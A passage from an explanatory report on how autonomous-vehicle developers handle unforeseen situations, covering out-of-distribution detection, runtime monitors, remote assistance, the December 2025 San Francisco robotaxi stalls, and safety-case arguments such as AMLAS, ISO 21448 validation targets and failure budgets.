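| Classes similar to the training classes (SSB-hard) | 55% | 63% |

A team that tuned on noise and checked the result on textures would think its detector was excellent, but the detector would miss many of the nature photographs. Li and colleagues found a likely reason. Keeping only the most useful dimensions of the embedding raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but which dimensions were useful depended on the kind of novelty. Those that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others, so a team can't pick the right dimensions for a kind of novelty it hasn't seen.

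Using the benchmark's own tuning images, five leading detectors scored 90–96% on novelties very unlike the training data but only 71–78% on novelties similar to it. The benchmark uses photographs that aren't road scenes, but corner cases such as the hand-held stop sign consist of familiar parts, so they probably belong with the similar novelties, which are harder to detect.

An alarm also gives little guidance on what to do next. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that different kinds of novelty produce heavily overlapping scores, even when detectors separate all of them well from familiar images. A car's software therefore can't use such a score to determine whether the cause is fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar vehicle.

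### Checking the planned path

Waymo runs a separate validation layer in each car. It checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a check can help with objects nobody foresaw. If lidar shows something solid ahead, a rule against driving into solid things applies equally to a pedestrian, a sofa and an elephant. Traffic laws are harder to enforce this way, because the check has to recognise a school bus before it can apply the school-bus rule. The layer is itself AI-based, so it may have gaps of its own.

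In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a simpler monitor on a pedestrian detector in simulation. Its rule required the detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. In 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke this rule 31 times without an internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, but the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenes, which would be far too high on the road.

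The two misses are more relevant to unforeseen cases. Both times the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this because it knows what each object is, but a car on the road would need a second, independent way to recognise the pedestrian. The 29 catches came from difficulties that the researchers had chosen in advance, so 94% isn't an estimate of how often the monitor would catch an unforeseen case.

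### When stopping is dangerous

If a car can't continue safely, it should reach what the vocabulary standard SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. Cars typically do this by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on their hazard lights (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026, *When Stopping Fails*). Milder responses include lowering the speed, leaving a longer gap or switching to a simpler backup controller. Slowing down helps even when the car can't identify what it has met. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so dropping from 30 to 20 mph cuts it by more than half.

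Stopping reduces risk only if everyone else can cope with a stationary car. Tandon and colleagues collected cases in which they couldn't:

- In 2026 a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew. First responders had to move it.
- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
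- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow streets and could not clear the way.
- A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit the person. With someone under the car, moving off can be worse than staying put.

Stopping is also dangerous on a railway crossing, in rising water, or in a fast lane where the driver behind has no time to react. The car therefore needs some information about its surroundings to choose a safe fallback, and in an unforeseen case that information may be wrong.

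### Asking a person

J3016 also defines remote assistance. As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes it, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets "a situation it cannot manage". The car still does the driving. Koopman considers these assistants essential to safety, because they supply the common sense that machine learning lacks. He sets four conditions for the arrangement to work:

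1. The car must know when to ask. Koopman calls this far from solved, since a car that is wrongly confident will simply carry on.
2. The person must understand the scene. A live picture may not show whether someone lying on the ground tripped or was struck, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The person must have enough time and control. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers about 270 metres in 20 seconds.
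4. The company must contain human error. If an assistant misjudges the colour of a traffic light, the car can't be expected to notice in time.

The fourth condition failed when a remote assistant told a Waymo car that an Austin school bus had no active signals. Remote staff also have limited control over the car. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a lane, but by February they had done so only in training. If each condition held 97% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 89% of the time.

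Nobody outside the companies knows how often self-driving cars request help from remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office put 14 questions to seven operators, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. According to Markey, the companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene.

Staffing figures give only a loose limit on the rate of requests. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. If each request took a minute and the agents never paused, they could answer about 700,000 a week, or one per six miles. The true rate must be lower, but it is probably well above one per 10,000 miles. That rate would produce only 400 requests a week, or one every 25 minutes for the whole team, which would not justify keeping 70 people on duty. Most requests presumably concern fairly ordinary situations.

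### How often would harm occur?

A small calculation can combine these defences. Let f be the number of novel cases per mile, r the share that the car recognises, h₁ the chance of harm in a missed case and h₂ the chance of harm in a recognised one. Then

harm per mile = f × [(1 − r) × h₁ + r × h₂]

Suppose a car meets one novel case per 10,000 miles and recognises 90% of them, and that harm follows in 1% of missed cases and 0.1% of recognised ones. Harm then occurs at a rate of 0.0001 × (0.001 + 0.0009) per mile, or about once every 5.3 million miles. All four inputs are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most. The table gives the millions of miles per harm.

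| Factor changed | Halved | Divided by 10 | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel cases per mile | 10.5 | 53 | 0.5 |
| Share of cases missed (10%) | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Harm in missed cases (1%) | 7.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Harm in recognised cases (0.1%) | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

The frequency of novel cases matters most because it multiplies all the other factors. A heavy tail makes this frequency hard to reduce by collecting data, but narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) can reduce it quickly. Improving any other factor alone can at best roughly double the distance between harms, because missed and recognised cases contribute almost equally to the harm. A perfect detector would still leave one harm per 10 million miles, all from cases the car recognised but handled badly. Cutting both the share of cases missed and the harm in recognised cases tenfold would raise the distance to about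 50 million miles.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Making the detector more sensitive might increase recognition from 90% to 95%, which would prevent 0.45 harms per 10 million miles. But if it also caused one needless stop per 1,000 miles, and one such stop in 10,000 caused harm, it would add one harm per 10 million miles, making the car less safe overall.

A single recognition rate can also hide situations where the car performs poorly. Suppose a ninth of novel cases happen at night, and the car recognises only half of those but 95% of the rest. The average is still 90%, but a service that ran only at night would cause one harm per 1.8 million miles. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to pooled failure rates for this reason and keep a separate estimate for each situation. They give each estimate an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W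 is usually 2 for a pass-or-fail result. The uncertainty is 0.02 with 98 observations and 1 with none, so a situation without evidence isn't mistaken for a safe one.

### The San Francisco power cut

The calculation also assumes that novel cases reach different cars at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars met dark traffic lights on the same evening.

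SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure seems to count stoppages, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco cites 1,593 stoppages from Waymo's data, and Waymo told the paper that just over 800 cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each car stopped about twice on average. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the stalls lasted two minutes or more.

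Confirmation requests built up over the evening, and cars waited at intersections for answers. As a rough model, suppose 800 cars each drive for five minutes between requests, each answer takes one minute, and all 70 agents work only on San Francisco. The cars would send about 133 requests a minute if none had to wait, but the agents can answer only 70, so each car would wait more than five minutes for an agent. If each car sent one request an hour instead, the agents would get about 13 a minute and the cars would hardly wait.

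Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo apologised but declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

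At Waymo's average mileage, 800 cars would drive about 70,000 miles in 11 hours. The calculation above predicts seven novel cases in that distance, with about a 1-in-75 chance of any harm. There were 1,593 stoppages that evening. The three known obstructions are about 0.2% of those, not far from the 0.1% assumed for recognised cases, although blocking a fire engine doesn't necessarily cause an injury. The assumption about severity was roughly right, but the predicted number of cases was more than 200 times too low.

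Human drivers react differently from one another, but computer drivers running the same software tend to react alike, so one weakness can stop many cars at once. Koopman calls this a common-cause failure in an interview with Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 2% chance of getting stuck in an emergency, about 20 will get stuck each time. If 1,000 cars share one weakness that has a 2% chance of appearing, the average is also 20, but all 1,000 get stuck in one emergency out of 50, on average, and none do in the rest. A city can plan for 20 stuck cars, but not easily for 1,000.

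Waymo has changed its software to give cars more information about power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the company can also send instructions directly to all cars in a widespread outage. This should reduce the number of requests, but a wrong instruction would mislead every car at once. The changes also address only one kind of unforeseen event that can affect many cars together. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

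Extra staff would help with any surprise that affects many cars at once. In the rough model, doubling the number of agents to 140 would nearly eliminate the wait. A California law now requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, which covers the hotline but not the cars' own queue. Koopman wants companies to rehearse an earthquake with the city, as US airports rehearse a crash every three years. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should demand proof that the fleet can handle an earthquake. A rehearsal can expose problems nobody listed beforehand, such as a wrong phone number or a missing surge plan.

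### Learning before someone is hurt

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for companies to track safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a specific safety claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false or in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. Each assumption in the harm calculation could become an indicator, such as "the car fails to recognise at most one novel case per 100,000 miles".

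Near misses are useful because they are much more common than harms. At four million miles a week, the example fleet would miss about 40 novel cases but cause less than one harm. If the share of missed cases doubled, the weekly count would rise to about 80, and the team would see the problem within a week. Reliably detecting a doubling in harms would take about three months.

Cases that the car did not recognise are hard to count because the car won't report them. People or an independent system must instead review a random sample of ordinary driving. At one missed case per 100,000 miles, a reviewer would have to cover hundreds of thousands of miles to find a few. Other indicators are easier to collect, including how long cars wait for an answer, how often a second assistant disagrees with the first, and how many times a car blocks an emergency vehicle.

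Waymo could have tracked an indicator of this kind before the power cut. It introduced its confirmation requests when the fleet was small, and it wrote afterwards that they had worked during smaller outages. A limit on the longest wait in each outage, recalculated for a fleet several times larger, might have shown that the next large outage would overwhelm the agents.

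## How can a safety case argue that data are sufficient without claiming they are complete?

A limit on how long cars wait for an answer, or on any other measurement, is useful only if the company has written down which claim a breach would disprove. A safety case links measurements to claims for the whole system. For the data, it claims that whatever is missing adds an acceptably small risk, which is weaker than claiming that nothing is missing, but which people can check.

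### The parts of an argument

An argument about the pedestrian detector that failed on yellow clothing might contain the following:

- Claim: the detector finds pedestrians often enough for the car to avoid them.
- Context: the car drives on city streets at up to 30 mph.
- Evidence: the detector found every pedestrian in a set of test recordings.
- Assumption: the recordings resemble the driving the car will do.
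- Defeater (a reason to doubt the claim): the team made all the recordings on dry days.

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that divides each claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the risk argument, which covers how the design reduces risk, from the confidence argument, which covers why anyone should believe the risk argument. Most doubts about unseen cases belong in the confidence argument, because they concern whether the test results apply to the road.

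### What "complete" means in AMLAS

AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues developed for machine-learning components, has six stages, and the third deals with data. Its data argument has two halves. One claims that the data requirements are good enough to produce a model that meets its safety requirements. The other claims that the data meet those requirements. In the road-sign example, they include:

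| Property | Requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images show only signs used on UK roads | Remove irrelevant signs from images taken in Germany |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check a random sample |
| Balance | Every sign has the same number of examples | Merge some classes and thin out others |
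| Completeness | The data include every viable combination of six listed features | Count the combinations and add synthetic heavy rain |

The six features are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Snow is not included. Each feature has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations per sign before the developers remove the impossible ones.

Under AMLAS, the developers must justify the list, perhaps with expert review and statistical analysis, but they don't have to prove that it contains everything that matters. Completeness here is therefore relative to the list. Tests on separate data can later show that the justification was wrong.

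### From completeness to an acceptable risk

ISO 21448 judges the whole function by its residual risk. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the steps, using the standard's example of automatic emergency braking:

1. Identify a hazardous behaviour. Here the car brakes for no reason, and another car may hit it from behind.
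2. Choose a benchmark. The example uses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
3. Turn the benchmark into an acceptance criterion A, the highest acceptable rate of harm per mile.
4. Choose a test method and derive a validation target, the result that the system must achieve to pass.
5. Run the test and compare the result with the target.

If the test consists of road driving and allows no hazardous events, the required distance is

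τ = −ln(α) / A

where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence this is the rule of three. If A is one collision per million miles, the car must drive 3 million miles without braking for no reason. If it does so once, it fails, and the team must start a new test. Extending the old one would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck.

For unknown hazardous scenarios, the standard recommends methods such as exploring real traffic and long-term fleet tests. Random driving can reveal a hazard that nobody has listed, so the validation target doesn't require a complete list of hazards, but the test routes must sufficiently cover the situations the car will meet.

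### Can validation be made cheaper?

For highly automated cars, the formula gives distances that nobody can realistically drive. Betschinske and colleagues therefore reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving.

The simplest is to accept less confidence. The standard's example uses 67%, and the standard sets no minimum. By the formula, raising confidence from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which would be right for a starting point of 63%.)

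A better-founded method takes into account that most false braking does no harm. Suppose another car is close behind in half of the cases, its driver fails to react in a tenth of those, and half of the resulting collisions are serious enough to count. Only one false braking in 40 then causes harm, so the acceptable rate of false braking is 40 times higher and the test distance falls from 3 million miles to 75,000. This reduction depends on the three probabilities, which are often given without confidence levels.

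Other methods save less than they seem to, or depend on unsettled choices:

- Sequential testing checks the results continually, so a team can carry on after a failure. At 99% confidence, it would shorten the minimum distance only if the test rejected good systems more than about 92% of the time.
- Bayesian statistics combine test results with an initial belief. Replacing a flat initial belief with another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, cuts the distance for 99% confidence by about 28% without any new evidence.
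- Extreme value analysis estimates the collision rate from near misses. It has needed much less driving in published studies, but the answer depends heavily on how the researchers measure a near miss.
- Scenario-based testing replaces miles with selected situations. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

They concluded that every method had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road driving. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that a car that drives itself but can hand control back to a person needs about as much road testing as today's supervised systems. That much testing is affordable, but the formula doesn't justify it.

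### A budget for failures

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, treat the acceptable failure rate as a budget. Their example is a component that must not overlook more than 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. They then add other considerations one at a time:

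| Added consideration | Failure rate that testing must show |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of inputs fall outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| The component detects at least 30% of its own failures | 0.21% |
| GPS detects about half of the out-of-scope inputs | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The second row accounts for unforeseen conditions. Nobody can test a representative sample of them, so Kläs and colleagues count every input outside the intended conditions as a failure. They use fleet data and expert judgement to estimate how common such inputs are. They count no safety benefit from advanced novelty detectors, because nobody has a representative set of novelties to test them on. They do count the benefit of GPS, which is easier to estimate.

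If the basic test is changed only to account for wrong labels, it permits fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

The method assumes that the test images are representative, and biased and incomplete datasets are left to future work. If the training data lack yellow raincoats but a random test sample includes them, the resulting failures still count against the budget. A gap shared by the training and test data is much more serious, because it makes the measured failure rate too low.

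### Tracing failures back to the data

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how a gap in the data becomes a failure on the road. In his model, a limitation in the training data can create a weakness, a particular input triggers it, and the resulting error becomes a failure if no later step corrects it. In the raincoat case, the limitation is the missing rainy days.

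Burton combines four kinds of evidence: the measured failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses, the share of errors that run-time defences catch, and measures taken during design. His example analysis of pedestrians missed because the model generalises poorly pairs a balanced training set with a comparison against other sensors. The training set is judged by its coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), so its balance is again relative to a list. The sensor comparison can catch a missed person whatever the reason for the miss, provided the other sensor doesn't share the weakness.

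A causal explanation can also be tested. If missing rain data caused the failures involving yellow clothing, adding rain data should reduce those failures. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the team shouldn't record the gap as closed. Burton acknowledges that a "leap of faith" remains between the evidence and the conclusion. He wants it to be as small as possible but gives no way to measure it.

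### Recording what could prove the argument wrong

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, developers search for defeaters as part of building the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that they must either address each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement.

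Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, present a defeater for almost any claim of relative completeness. People describe an operational design domain (ODD) in terms of roads, weather and traffic, but a neural network divides the world according to patterns in numbers. In their example, a network labels street art on a building as a bus. A dataset can therefore cover the human description fully and still lack examples the network needed. They propose investigating the network to find its actual operating domain, but are unsure how feasible this is.

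The three approaches complement one another. Kläs and colleagues' budget shows whether the known deductions add up to an acceptable total. Burton's chain helps a team find deductions it has left out. Defeaters record doubts that nobody can yet quantify. If a team had to start with only one, the budget would be the best choice, because a test can prove it wrong.

### A worked argument for a pedestrian detector

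Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on one city's streets at up to 30 mph, day and night but not in snow. The figures here are invented.

The company accepts at most one injury per 100 million miles caused by the detector missing a pedestrian. It assumes that a separate lidar check catches 99% of those misses, and that one in ten of the rest causes an injury. The detector can therefore be allowed to miss at most one pedestrian per 100,000 miles. The car meets a pedestrian it must respond to once every 10 miles, so the top claim is that the detector misses at most 10 in 100,000 of these pedestrians.

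To test this, the team takes a random sample of driving from a whole year. People find the pedestrians in it without the detector's help, because otherwise they might overlook the same ones. In 100,000 encounters, the detector misses nobody. The budget is then:

| Source of possible misses | Upper limit per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Test result, by the rule of three | 3 |
| People that both the labellers and the detector overlooked | 2 |
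| Encounters outside the intended conditions, all counted as misses | 3 |
| Total | 8 |

The total is below 10, so the claim passes. The first two limits each have 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The third limit is an expert judgement and has no confidence level.

The company records the remaining doubts next to the claims they affect:

| Claim and evidence | Doubt about unseen cases | Who accepts it | Field evidence that would overturn the claim |
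|---|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the listed conditions (counts of each combination) | The list may omit something that affects the detector | Safety manager | Several missed people share a feature that isn't on the list |
| The test sample resembles real use (random driving from all seasons) | Something new may have appeared since | Safety manager | New kinds of encounter appear faster than the sample predicted |
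| The detector misses few enough people (no misses in 100,000 encounters) | It may always miss one small group | Safety board | More than 20 misses in a million miles |
| The car rarely leaves its intended conditions (expert estimate) | The experts may be wrong | Head of operations | More than 3 in 100,000 encounters fall outside |
| Lidar catches 99% of misses (it caught all 300 by earlier versions) | Both systems may fail on the same unusual person | Safety board | Two people missed by both systems in a million miles |

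Someone outside the perception team decides whether to accept a doubt about the team's work, and that person needs the authority to restrict the service if field evidence supports the doubt. The limit of 20 misses allows for chance, since a detector performing exactly at its permitted rate would exceed it in only about 1 in 600 periods of a million miles. Each entry also needs a review trigger, such as a new city or sensor, that reopens it before any misses occur.

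If people in yellow raincoats make up one encounter in 5,000, the test sample contains about 20 of them. A detector that can't recognise them will almost certainly fail the test, even though nobody listed clothing colour. If the team had recorded only in dry months, the same detector could have passed. The second row of the table protects better against this hazard than the first.

The third row covers a weakness that the budget can't fix. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a person using an unusual mobility aid, and the detector misses every such person. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none. The overall rate could still be acceptable, but it wouldn't show the risk to these people. The company should set separate limits for any vulnerable groups it can name, and collect enriched test data for them.

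In medicine, developers have already had to reopen an argument of this kind because of evidence from deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer diagnosis system, now in clinical use, whose developers had applied AMLAS. Deployment revealed hazards that the design work had missed, including cases where the system correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue, so the developers had to revisit their hazard analysis.

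### What standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600 gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable but, as Loba and colleagues note, no process or requirements for constructing the argument. The standard's safety performance indicators help with unknowns, because even an unforeseen event can push an indicator past its limit.

The United Nations has also chosen the safety-case approach. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-regulation forum adopted two regulations on automated driving, which FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to:

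- run a safety management system;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- document a safety case;
- monitor and report on the vehicles after release.

A March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, the same kind of standard as in ISO 21448.

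The rules take effect in late July 2026 according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but in January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The dates may apply to different regulations.

The European Union is among the markets that endorsed the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, also require manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them.

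### Invented numbers, persuasive writing and missing thresholds

Critics can fairly object that some of the confidence figures are guesses. In the stop-sign example, experts put out-of-scope inputs at 0.05%. If they had said 0.2%, that would have used up the whole budget, and no test result could have met the target. In the pedestrian example, raising the expert estimate from 3 to 6 brings the total to 11, and the claim fails.

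Leaving the estimate out would be worse, because that amounts to assuming the quantity is zero. Writing it down lets a reviewer change it and see how the conclusion is affected. When doubling a guess reverses the conclusion, as it does here, the company should measure the quantity or restrict the service before relying on the argument.

Another criticism is that people write safety cases to persuade. Chen and colleagues report that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. Loba and colleagues find that manufacturers' public safety reports often lack a coherent argument, and that the self-driving company Aurora published the structure of its argument without the supporting evidence.

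Requiring defeaters helps, especially if independent reviewers look for them, but a list of defeaters can be incomplete in the same way as a list of driving conditions. Reviewers who share the developers' view of the world may also dismiss a valid objection as not credible. "Indefeasible" should therefore mean only that the argument has survived a serious attempt to defeat it.

The hardest criticism to answer is that there is no agreed threshold for "sufficient". For driverless trains, the threshold depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses systems that detect obstacles on the track. One simple approach assumes that a human driver makes one error per 1,000 hours, which sets a demanding standard for a machine. But another analysis found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions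 with obstacles even in good visibility, which suggests a much lower standard. Existing driverless metros don't settle which standard to use, because they run in protected environments.

The German safe.trAIn project chose a limit of 1% for the chance that the system fails when needed. By the rule of three, 300 independent test obstacles with no failures would support that limit at 95% confidence. Thomas and Conrad also favour dividing the ODD into small parts and checking the data and performance in each. If there were 1,000 parts, supporting the 1% limit separately in each would take 300,000 obstacles. Using 300 obstacles across the whole ODD requires far less testing, but it could miss a part in which the system always fails.

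No dataset can determine whether 1% is acceptable, or whether it must hold in every part of the domain, because those are decisions about who may bear how much risk. A safety case can at least state these decisions openly, so that a regulator can reject the threshold even when the evidence meets it.
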